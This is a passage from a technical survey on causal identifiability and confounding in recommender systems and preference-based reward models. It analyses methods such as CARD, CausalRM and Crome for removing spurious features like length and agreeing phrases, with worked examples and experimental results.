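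Miao, Hu and colleagues do not need to limit the number of active causes if the analyst has a variable, such as a proxy, that does not directly affect the outcome. One such variable can be enough for a one-dimensional confounder, because the pattern among the causes provides the rest of the information.

### What users see and how they rate it

Recommender systems have this kind of confounding because users don't see a random sample of items. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of wealthier users, who see more expensive items because they have bought such items before, and who may also judge quality more strictly. A system trained on their ratings can underrate expensive items. Preference data can have a similar problem if an annotator's aim influences both the prompts and the choices.

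The deconfounder would treat exposure to each item as a cause and infer wealth from the list of items a user has seen. Zhang and colleagues show why this can fail even if the inferred distribution of wealth is correct. In an example adapted from theirs, half of all users are wealthy, but only 10% of those with a certain viewing history are. Among users with this history, 60% like a certain item. We want to know what share of all users would like it if they had the same history.

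The data do not show how many of the wealthy 10% liked the item. If none did, 67% of the others must have liked it, and the share for all users would be 33%. If all of them did, 56% of the others must have liked it, and the share for all users would be 78%. More data with the same variables would not narrow this range.

Now suppose we also know whether each user usually buys expensive goods. Among users with this viewing history, 30% of those who do are wealthy and 50% like the item. Among those who don't, 5% are wealthy and 62.5% like it. Writing r₁ and r₀ for the shares of wealthy and other users who like the item,

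0.3r₁ + 0.7r₀ = 0.5,
0.05r₁ + 0.95r₀ = 0.625.

This gives r₁ = 0.15 and r₀ = 0.65, so 40% of all users would like the item. The calculation takes the percentages of wealthy users from the factor model and assumes that buying habits affect ratings only through wealth and exposure. That assumption is questionable, since people who buy expensive goods may simply like them.

Zhang and colleagues implemented the idea with an identifiable variational autoencoder, using user features as the auxiliary variable. They tested it on three datasets that include ratings of randomly chosen items. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, their method scored 0.574, 0.646 and 0.409, and a version without the proxy scored 0.526, 0.641 and 0.407. The only clear gain was on the smallest dataset, which has 290 users. On the other two, inferring a confounder from exposure alone worked almost as well, although no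 theorem guarantees that it will.

### Surrogates with several latent causes

Many methods for finding latent variables require each one to have "pure children", observed variables that depend only on it and noise. *Recovery of Causal Graph Involving Latent Variables via Homologous Surrogates* (Li, Wang and Liu, 2025) relaxes this requirement. A homologous surrogate of a latent variable may also depend on other latent variables, but only ones that influence that variable. For example, a company's share price depends on its intrinsic value and on the state of the economy. Since the economy also influences intrinsic value, the share price is a homologous surrogate of intrinsic value but not a pure child.

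Their method first estimates and subtracts the effects of variables that nothing else in the model influences. Once the economy's contribution is removed, the share price depends only on what remains of intrinsic value, so the method can treat the price like a pure child. The analyst need not specify in advance which observed variables are surrogates, because the method finds them using independence tests.

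If every latent variable has at least one homologous surrogate and at least two direct effects, the data determine which variables influence which others, directly or indirectly. Under a stronger assumption about surrogates, the data also determine which influences are direct. These results hold only for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, so they don't extend to a neural network's mixing function.

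### Using several data sources

The source of the data can take the place of a proxy. *Long-Term Individual Causal Effect Estimation via Identifiable Latent Representation Learning* (Cai, Wan et al., 2025) studies how drivers' income affects whether they stay with a ride-hailing company. Household expenses are an unobserved confounder, and the city the data come from is the auxiliary variable. Under the conditions of the 2019 theorem on nonlinear independent component analysis, the method recovers each latent confounder up to an invertible transformation. This is enough to adjust for a confounder U, because drivers have the same transformed value exactly when they have the same U.

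If there are five confounders, the theorem requires data from 11 cities. Cai and colleagues also use a short-term experiment to estimate the early effects of the treatment. They then use the observational data to link these effects to the long-term outcome.

*Addressing Instrument-Outcome Confounding in Mendelian Randomization through Representation Learning* (Huang, Robinson and Locatello, 2026) uses data from several populations to recover a valid instrument rather than the confounder. An instrument is a variable that influences the cause, is unrelated to the confounder and affects the outcome only through the cause. Epidemiologists often use genetic variants as instruments, but ancestry can influence both the variants and the disease. Huang and colleagues assume that the variants mix a valid part, whose distribution is the same in every population, with an independent invalid part whose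 distribution varies. If the mixing is polynomial and the invalid part varies enough, they recover the valid part up to a linear map and a shift. This ambiguity is harmless because any invertible transformation of a valid instrument is also a valid instrument.

### Predicting when the confounder shifts

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is about predicting an outcome in a new population where the confounder has a different distribution. In the jargon example, the new population could be a website with far fewer experts. The method needs either one discrete proxy or several data sources, only one of which has to include the outcome.

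Their confounder U takes finitely many values. Given U, the proxy W must be independent of the observed features X, so

P(W | X = x) = Σ_u P(W | U = u) P(U = u | X = x).

Only the left side is observed. The matrix P(W | U) must have rank equal to the number of confounder values, so the proxy again needs at least that many categories. Even then, many pairs of factors on the right can give the same product. Prashant and colleagues therefore assume that each value of U has probability at least η given some x, where η is greater than one half. Cases that almost certainly involve an expert then reveal the proxy's distribution among experts.

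Up to relabelling the values of U, the error in P(U | X) is at most a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This ratio is 2 when η = 0.6, 0.125 when η = 0.9 and about 0.01 when η = 0.99. A high η is therefore good for prediction, even though it can leave too little overlap to estimate effects. The method learns a separate predictor for each value of U, then estimates how common each value is in the new population and reweights the predictors. It does not need the proxy there, but it can't handle a value of U that never occurred in training.

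## What preference data reveal and what they hide

Developers usually train reward models on choices between two responses. A choice gives less information than a rating of each response, and it is harder to interpret when nobody recorded who made it or what they were trying to judge.

### Differences within a prompt

Suppose people prefer response y to response y' with probability p. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the rewards gives

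r(x, y) − r(x, y') = log(p / (1 − p)).

The right side is the log odds. If one response wins 73% of the time, its reward is 1 higher than the other's. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that choices identify this difference between the rewards but not the rewards themselves. Adding any function b(x) of the prompt to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because both responses answer the same prompt.

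The unknown shift does not affect which response to a prompt scores highest. It also doesn't affect which language model earns the highest average score on a fixed set of prompts, because every model's average moves by the same amount. But it does affect which responses a developer keeps after discarding all those that score below some threshold. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code. We can't learn from such data whether a certain poem is better than a certain program.

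The same thing can happen within a prompt. If annotators compare response 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, but never across these pairs, each pair has its own unknown constant. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore defines identifiability relative to the graph of comparisons.

It's also possible that no reward function fits the choices. If response 1 beats 2 and response 2 beats 3, each 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula requires 1 to beat 3 88% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, no reward function fits all three percentages. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training then finds the closest Bradley-Terry probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

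Even a perfect fit does not guarantee that the rewards are the ones we want. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who sometimes fall back on a default, such as picking the longer response. The log odds are then

β(v − v') + η,

where v and v' are the rewards on careful reflection, β is the annotator's attention to that pair, and η is the default. For any rewards and any attention levels, some set of defaults fits the choices exactly. In the running example, the long, weaker response beat the short, correct one 62% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.5. Its reward could really be higher by 0.5. Or its reward could be lower by 1, with a default of 1.5 in favour of length.

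### The annotator theorem with choices instead of ratings

The theorem of Ng and colleagues that uses several annotators assumes that we observe each annotator's noisy reward for each text. Most of it survives if we observe only Bradley-Terry choices, provided that we know who made each one. (This adaptation is original.) Let D = h(x, y) − h(x, y') be the difference between the factors of two responses to the same prompt. Annotator k's log odds are then w_k · D, and the four assumptions change as follows:

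- **A2** holds automatically, because different log odds give different choice probabilities.
- **A3** must now apply to differences. There must be n compared pairs whose vectors D are linearly independent. A factor that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, always has a difference of zero and cannot be recovered.
- **A4** and **A5** concern only the annotators' weights, so they stay the same.

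The rest of the proof compares which weights are zero in the true model and in a rival, and it needs no change. The conclusion becomes

Ẑ_C(x, y) = M Z_C(x, y) + c(x),

where M is an invertible matrix and c is an unknown function of the prompt. This is weaker than subspace identifiability, because c(x) can contain anything about the prompt. Within a prompt it cancels, so a linear reward model can still rank the responses correctly.

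The theorem also holds if some annotators choose more consistently than others. An annotator's choices reveal their weights only relative to the noise in their decisions, but rescaling all the weights leaves the zeros in place. An annotator who systematically picks the worse response is more of a problem. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that if experts' reliability is unknown and may be negative, choices determine the reward only up to a constant and its sign, so someone has to specify which end of the scale is good.

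Annotators' default choices are a more serious problem. If annotator 3 doesn't value length but picks the longer response when distracted, length gets a nonzero weight in that annotator's choices. The theorem requires an annotator whose choices don't depend on length, and there may then be none left.

Choices also require more data than ratings. In the earlier example, distinguishing a length weight of 0.01 from zero took about 38,000 ratings. With independent responses and the same weight in the Bradley-Terry formula, making that distinction takes at least 77,000 choices, and more if other factors make the choices predictable.

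### Choices as potential outcomes

A reward model has to predict choices between texts that nobody has compared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a problem of causal inference. Let L(x; y, y') be 1 if a person would choose y over y' when shown both as responses to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. These values are called potential outcomes. Each person has one for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but we observe only those for the texts the person saw.

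The average potential outcome equals the average choice in the data under three conditions:

- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the person would make for those texts.
- **Unconfoundedness.** People's potential choices are independent of which texts they see.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of prompt and responses has a positive probability of appearing.

The last condition is hopeless for text, since almost every possible response is missing from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about latent factors. Latent sufficiency means that the rewards depend on the texts only through certain factors of the prompt, Z^X, and of the response in context, Z^T. Latent overlap means that every combination of these factors, for the prompt and both responses, can occur. Then

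E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L | Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z'^T = z'^T].

In other words, we can predict a choice between two new responses from past choices between responses with the same factors.

The prompt's factors matter even though a prompt-dependent shift cancels, because they can change what makes a response good. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, a summary should be more concise than creative writing.

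This result takes the factors as given, so an analyst still needs to recover them another way. It also identifies whatever influences the choices, so if annotators like padding, the reward will still include it.

### Users who write their own prompts

In many preference datasets, the person who asks the question also picks between the two answers. Unconfoundedness is then doubtful, because a person's background can affect both the question and the choice, as with the medical experts described earlier, who ask about niche topics and like jargon.

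Suppose half of the users are experts. On any question, experts choose the answer with jargon 80% of the time and other users 30% of the time, so the average is 55%. But experts write 90% of the niche prompts and 10% of the everyday ones. In the data, jargon will win 75% of the time on niche prompts and 35% on everyday ones. A reward model will learn that the topic determines whether jargon is good, although nobody's taste depends on the topic.

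These predictions are correct on average as long as the same people keep asking the same questions. They go wrong when the mix of users changes, for instance when patients start asking the niche questions.

Without randomly assigned prompts, the analyst can still adjust for recorded expertise, but this requires overlap within each group. If no patient in the data asked a niche question, we have no direct evidence of what patients want from answers to such questions.

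### Factors that rarely disagree

Overlap can hold in principle and still be too weak to help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and labelled the response with the higher reward as the winner. The reward model received only the texts and labels.

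The experiment used four training sets of 15,000 response pairs, which differed in the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. One test set had the same correlation as the training data. The other contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

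| Training correlation | Pairs in which the two factors disagree | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column gives the share of pairs in which the two factors favor different responses. It follows from their formula for normally distributed differences, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. Only these pairs show how much each factor counts, because a response that is better on both factors wins whatever the (positive) weights are.

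The shifted test is harder even without correlation in training, probably because the two factors oppose each other, which brings the rewards closer together. The correlation therefore lowers the result from 64.5% to 57.8% on this test, compared with a fall of 1.7 points on familiar data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would hardly notice the problem. The problem is also realistic, since the two scores have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback.

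Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical failure rather than a failure of identifiability. Pairs in which the factors disagree are rare at a correlation of 0.9, but they exist, so unlimited data would determine the weights. The same distinction applies in ordinary linear regression. Estimating each coefficient takes about 5.3 times as much data when two predictors are correlated at 0.9 as when they are uncorrelated, and no amount of data is enough when the correlation is exactly 1. Since all four training sets were the same size, the experiment does not show how much extra data a reward model would need.

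### When aims and prompts coincide

A second study by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar includes the case where overlap disappears. It uses HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless. The two halves also contain different kinds of prompts, because people testing for harm write prompts meant to provoke it.

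Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had added synthetic labels that judge each half by the other half's standard. This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to vary how often the annotator's aim matched the type of prompt, from 50% of the 30,000 training comparisons to 100%. They trained three reward models, all of which received the aim as an input:

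- The base model adds the aim to the numerical representation of the text and processes both together.
- The multihead model first learns a representation from the text alone, then uses a separate network to score it for each aim.
- The adversarial model also has a network that tries to predict the aim from the representation. Training penalises the representation when this network succeeds.

| Training pairs with matching aim and prompt | Base, mismatched test | Multihead, mismatched test | Adversarial, mismatched test | Adversarial, matched test |
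|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With 90% matching, 3,000 training pairs still break the pattern, and the adversarial model makes the best use of them. With 100% matching, the training data contain no helpfulness judgements on prompts meant to provoke harm. All three models then score just below 55% on mismatched pairs, not far above chance, and the adversarial model does worst. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that latent overlap is probably violated. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better architecture would make up for the missing comparisons.

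The annotator's aim served as the surrogate in this study. The spurious factor was the type of prompt, which the models never saw, and the adversarial model removed it by making the representation uninformative about the aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real users' aims are usually unobserved, and suggest asking users to explain their choices or inferring their aims from demographic data and past behaviour.

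### Averaging over people nobody recorded

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity, aim or mood. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of being preferred to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can assign any score to any response.

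The Borda count can depend on responses that nobody ranks first. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a padded answer first, a concise answer second, and a concise answer with a mistake last. The other 40% rank the concise answer first, the mistaken one second, and the padded one last. The padded answer beats the concise one 60% of the time. But its average win rate against the other two is 60%, and the concise answer's is 70%, so the reward model scores the concise answer higher. If the developer leaves the mistaken answer out of the dataset, the padded answer gets the higher score.

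Preference data also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units from hearing about it, while the others lose 1 unit because it wastes their time. Mentioning the grant gains users 1.2 units on average, but 80% of them choose the answer without it.

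If the low-income users gained only 1 unit, the average would be a loss of 0.6, but everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the analysis to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, and finds that this method also follows the Borda count.

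Averaging gives the right ranking if individual deviations from the average utility are independent and identically distributed across responses and their distribution meets a mild condition. When people differ in their taste for length, the deviations are not identically distributed, because those differences matter more for a long response than for a short one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF and measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. The rate was 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness judgements, 52.4% for the one trained on helpfulness judgements, and 25.1% for the one trained on both without labels to distinguish them.

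One proposal is to learn a distribution of scores for each response, which can reveal hidden context. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer can tell from a low figure that something is missing, but not what.

### Opposite preferences that cancel out

Choices between two responses can hide a disagreement completely. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and each person makes a single anonymous choice. If half the population has weights β and the other half has −β, every response wins exactly half the time, whatever β is.

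An unequal split is ambiguous too. Consider responses of equal quality that differ only in length, and compare two populations (this example is original):

- In population A, 60% of people have a length weight of +1 and 40% have −1.
- In population B, 20% have a weight of +1 and 80% ignore length.

One person with weight +1 and one with −1 together produce the same choices as two people who don't care. Cancelling the opposed pairs in A therefore gives B. The table shows choices among a long, a medium and a short response, with lengths 1, 0 and −1.

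| Choice | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 55% | 55% |
| Long over short | 58% | 58% |
| Long, out of all three | 44% | 40% |
| Medium, out of all three | 24% | 32% |
| Short, out of all three | 32% | 28% |

Every comparison of two responses gives the same result in populations A and B. The annotator theorem would still apply to them differently, because everyone in A uses length and most people in B ignore it.

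Offering all three responses at once resolves the ambiguity. People with strong tastes in either direction avoid the medium response, so fewer people choose it in A. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics, which proves that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights. It has three further conditions:

- The distribution's moments do not grow too fast, which is true of normal and uniform distributions.
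- The features vary over an open region around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the texts they see.

The last condition fails when users write their own prompts, so a third option does not remove confounding. The theorem also assumes the features are known, but a developer worried about spurious factors has to find them first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that with two types of people, pairwise choices identify each type's Bradley-Terry model except in a set of cases with measure zero. The exceptions include the case where the two types have exactly opposed preferences and are equally common.

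Pairwise choices can distinguish populations A and B if everyone in both also gives quality a weight of 1, so that nobody's weights are the exact opposite of anyone else's. If one response is 2 units better and 2 units longer than another, it wins 79% of the time in A and 90% in B. This difference distinguishes the populations only if the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, because inattention to certain pairs could also produce it.

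In one experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice between short phrases describing behaviour. They fitted several language models at once and measured how well the best one predicted each personality. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained with the personalities known reached 71% to 77%, so the types were still hard to recover even though they were identifiable.

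If the data record who made each choice, people don't need to choose among three options. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the probabilities of enough different pairwise choices determine one person's weights, as the annotator theorem also requires. There must be at least as many different pairs as features, and a realistic reward model could have thousands of features.

### Asking for more than one choice

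An even split on a single question can have several causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three quantities: the average preference μ, from −1 to 1; lasting disagreement between people, τ; and the share of cases α in which someone has no preference but the interface forces a choice. Anonymous choices between two responses determine only μ. They prove that the other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

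α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

An even split gives μ = 0 whether people are divided into two firm camps (τ = 1, α = 0), everyone is choosing at random because they have no preference (τ = 0, α = 1), or everyone has a weak, unstable preference (τ = 0, α = 0). A developer might want to personalise the model in the first case and collect different data in the others.

Asking the same person twice identifies τ, which equals twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. If those rates are 50% and 10%, τ is 0.8. The two answers must be independent given the person's stable views, so an annotator who remembers the first answer will make disagreement look more lasting than it is. Letting people decline to choose identifies α.

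These methods need many repeated answers if applied to each question separately. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee the right decision for every question. For 1,000 questions, 95% confidence, and values at least 0.1 from the decision thresholds, their formula gives about 37,000 repeated pairs of answers per question. That bound is conservative, and their simulations used at most 64 pairs per question. But a typical preference dataset has far fewer than even 64 labels for each pair of responses.

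Judgements of single responses can supply the missing scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assumes that people's rewards for a response are normally distributed and measures what share of them exceed each of two fixed levels. Suppose the level for "acceptable" is 0 and the level for "excellent" is 1. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its rewards have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Because the levels are the same for every prompt, they also remove the prompt-dependent shift, as long as people apply the same standard of "acceptable" to a poem as to a program.

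## How the methods perform in experiments

The theorems assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly. Developers have neither, and preference data also violate several of the other assumptions, so only experiments can show whether the scores from a reward model built on these ideas are unaffected by length or flattery. Ng and colleagues built and tested one such model, called CARD (Causal Reward Disentanglement).

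### How CARD works

CARD first learns a representation of each text that consists of two blocks, Ẑ_C and Ẑ_S. It then trains a reward model on Ẑ_C alone.

The first stage uses a variational autoencoder. BERT, a small language model from 2018, converts the prompt and response into numbers, and two further networks turn these into a mean and a variance for each coordinate of Ẑ_C and Ẑ_S. The decoder feeds the coordinates into GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, which tries to reproduce the original text. Training minimises

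−E[log p(T | Ẑ)] + β KL(q(Ẑ | T) ‖ p(Ẑ | S)) + λ E[HSIC(Ẑ_C, S)].

- **Reconstruction.** The first term is large when the decoder gives the original text a low probability. It forces the two blocks together to retain the text's content.
- **Match to the prior.** The second term compares the encoder's distribution q for a text with the prior p, the distribution that the model expects at that value of the surrogate.
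- **Independence.** HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence of any form, including nonlinear dependence. The third term penalises any dependence between Ẑ_C and the surrogate.

Most of the theory is in the prior, which puts the factors in a fixed order, with the non-spurious ones first, and lets each factor depend on all earlier ones. A normalizing flow, an invertible network that converts random noise into a chosen distribution, models each factor. Only the flows for the spurious factors can change with S, so the second term already pushes Ẑ_C towards having the same distribution at every value of S. Ng and colleagues say the first two terms are enough in theory, and they added the third because it helped with limited data.

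That theoretical argument requires β = 1, which makes the first two terms a bound on the likelihood of the data. In the text experiments β is 0.1 and λ is 3, so a low loss does not guarantee that the model matches the data's distribution. The loss also does not rule out the rotation by an angle that depends on padding, because with flexible enough networks the rotated factors would do as well as the true ones on all three terms.

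In the second stage, a small network with 128 hidden units turns Ẑ_C into a score, and ordinary Bradley-Terry training fits the network to the choices.

### Results for CARD

In the first test, described earlier, CARD reached an average R² of 0.83 on simulated data with a two-valued surrogate. The factors had a random causal structure, and a two-layer neural network mixed them.

The other two tests used text. For sycophancy, Ng and colleagues used factual questions where the user suggests an answer, which is correct in some prompts and incorrect in others. The preferred response is always the correct one. In the training data, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of prompts with a correct suggestion, and to the rejected response in 20% of prompts with an incorrect one. In the test data, they varied the first percentage to as low as 10% and the second to as high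 as 90%, so that the phrase mostly accompanied wrong answers.

The concept bias experiment used a preference dataset made from shoe reviews. Each prompt was a request to label a review as positive or negative, and the preferred response was the correct label. In training, the positive reviews were about colour and the negative ones about size. The test sets ranged from the same pattern to its exact opposite.

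The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst test set, averaged over eight runs. CRM is an earlier causal reward model that penalises differences in reward between values of the spurious variable. Ng and colleagues used the penalty strength that worked best for CRM.

| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Plain reward model on BERT representations | 0.47 | 0.31 |
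| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On every sycophancy test set, CARD scored within 0.05 of a reward model trained without the added phrase, so that model cannot have scored much above 0.68 on CARD's worst test set. These are weak reward models, and Ng and colleagues did not train a language model against any of them. Such training could expose errors that a fixed test set does not contain.

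An ablation on the concept-bias data compares reward models trained on different parts of the representation. Bias@C measures how much a model relies on the concept, and values near zero are better.

| Input to the reward model | Worst-case accuracy | Average Bias@C |
|---|---|---|
| Ẑ_C | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Ẑ_S | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Removing Ẑ_S clearly reduces the bias measure but explains little of the gain in accuracy. A reward model that uses both blocks reaches 0.55, against 0.31 for the plain model, so 0.24 of CARD's 0.29 advantage comes from replacing BERT's representation with the autoencoder's. The separation also seems incomplete. A model trained on Ẑ_S alone should do very badly when the concept is reversed, but it scores above chance.

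### Do the test data satisfy the theorem?

All three experiments use a surrogate, so they can test only the surrogate theorem. It requires the factors that matter to be independent of S, and neither text dataset meets this requirement. (The calculations in this part are original.)

Suppose that S records whether the agreeing phrase is present, and that prompts with correct and incorrect suggestions are equally common. The phrase then appears in 0.5 × 80% = 40% of correct answers and 0.5 × 20% = 10% of incorrect ones. Among responses with the phrase, 80% are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness therefore depends on S, so it is a spurious factor under the theorem's definition, and perfect recovery of Z_C would discard it.

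CARD probably works here because its penalty is limited. Correctness has a correlation of only 0.35 with the phrase, so the penalty is much larger for a coordinate that detects the phrase than for one that detects correctness. A stronger penalty could make the reward model worse. Since the phrase was added according to which answer was correct, independence from S among equally correct responses is a better fit, which is the condition Veitch and colleagues derive for outcomes that influence the text.

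Relying on the phrase gives a model only a modest advantage in training. The phrase appears in half of the pairs, so a model that picks the response containing it, and guesses when neither does, is right 65% of the time in training and 30% of the time on the hardest test set. The plain model was right 47% of the time on that test set, so it had also learned something about correctness.

The concept-bias data are further from meeting the theorem's assumptions. If the filtering was exact, every training review about colour is positive and every one about size is negative. Sentiment then depends completely on the surrogate, so overlap fails.

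The independence penalty cannot help either. A reward model that uses only the concept could give a score of 1 to "positive" for reviews about colour and to "negative" for reviews about size, and 0 to the other labels. If each review appears once with each label, half of the scores for each concept are 1, so the scores are independent of S. They are also correct for every training example, so nothing in the training data rules this model out, but it would get every answer wrong on the fully reversed test set. CARD's 0.60 must come from which patterns its networks learn most easily.

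Both datasets create bias by making the surrogate correlated with the right answer. The theorem covers a different source of bias, in which quality is unrelated to length but annotators reward length anyway. An experiment on that case would test the theory more fairly.

### CausalRM

A developer who does not know which spurious factors to expect has no surrogate to give to CARD. CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs only the recorded choices. A language model turns the prompt and response into a vector h, and an encoder splits h into causal factors z_c, with 128 coordinates, and non-causal factors z_nc, with 512. A linear layer computes the reward from z_c. The training objective has five parts:

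L_pref + λ₁KL_c + λ₂L_rec + λ₃KL_nc − λ₄L_adv.

L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each block carries, and L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both blocks. L_adv is the error of an adversary, a second linear layer that predicts the choices from z_nc. The adversary is trained to reduce this error and the encoder is trained to increase it, which removes information about the choices from z_nc.

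This objective does not distinguish spurious predictive features from non-spurious ones. If long answers were usually preferred in the training data, length helps predict the choices, so the adversary pushes it out of z_nc and the preference loss encourages z_c to encode it. Only the limit on information in z_c discourages z_c from encoding length.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless report better results than three alternatives. InfoRM limits the information in a single block, and GoalRM adds an objective that separates preferred from rejected responses. The models have 7 billion parameters and are trained on mathematical solutions or Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. All figures are percentages.

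| Test | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, choices, familiar data | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics, choices, new datasets | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Dialogue, choices, familiar data | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue, choices, new datasets | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers after reinforcement learning, familiar data | 67.8 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
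| Correct answers after reinforcement learning, new datasets | 83.1 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 89.6 |

Unlike the CARD experiments, these include a language model trained against each reward model. InfoRM's figures are low because its language model increasingly left out the final answer in the required format, so many solutions could not be marked. In dialogue on familiar data, another language model judging the responses preferred the CausalRM-trained model in 55% of comparisons and the standard one in 12%, with ties in the rest.

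To test the effect of a spurious feature directly, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training dialogues. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected responses. CausalRM's accuracy was 70.6%, 1.7 points below that of a version trained without the phrase. The standard model's accuracy fell 11.4 points to 59.2%. Two methods that require the spurious feature to be specified in advance reached 66.7% and 67.1%.

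The objective does not explain this success. If the phrase was added independently to the two responses in a pair, a model that picks the response with the phrase when only one has it, and guesses otherwise, would predict 80% of the training choices. CausalRM's accuracy is only 72.3% on ordinary dialogues from the same source, so using the phrase should have lowered its preference loss.

The evidence on length is weaker because nobody changed the length of any answer. Yang and colleagues sorted preferred mathematical solutions by length and compared the average reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.12 for ODIN, a method designed to remove length bias. But long solutions may answer harder problems, so similar averages across groups do not show that padding a solution would leave its reward unchanged.

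One experiment changed only the final answers of solutions. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowered CausalRM's reward in 86% of cases, against 65% for the standard model. This shows that CausalRM is more sensitive to correctness, which should affect the reward. A test of invariance alone would miss this difference, since a constant reward is invariant to everything.

### Does CausalRM have an identifiability guarantee?

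Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are identifiable up to an invertible transformation, but the theorem does not apply to the model as they train it. The theorem assumes data from several environments that change only the spurious factors, and a representation with the same distribution in every environment. The training method uses no environment labels, and its loss has no term that enforces this invariance.

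The theorem also assumes that the representation is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the text that helps predict the reward. This assumption is a useful addition to the surrogate theorem because it excludes the rotation that depends on padding, which loses information about correctness.

A sufficient representation can still contain extra information. In the earlier example of two websites with average padding of −1 and +1, the pair (Q, |L|) is sufficient for a reward that depends on quality, and it has the same distribution on both websites. The theorem relies on a condition like A1 to exclude such pairs, but that condition cannot hold when the spurious factors are continuous and the number of environments is finite.

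The theorem also counts padding as a causal factor if annotators like it.

### Crome: rewriting answers instead of naming biases

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take the opposite approach to a surrogate. Their method, Crome, asks a language model to list the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, and nobody has to list the spurious factors. It then adds two kinds of training pair to the data:

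- **Causal pairs.** The language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one listed quality. The better version is labelled as preferred.
- **Neutral pairs.** Two existing answers are matched with an unrelated question and labelled as a tie. Since neither answers the question, differences in length or style should not affect the score.

For a neutral pair whose scores differ by Δ, the loss is −½[log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)], which is smallest when Δ = 0.

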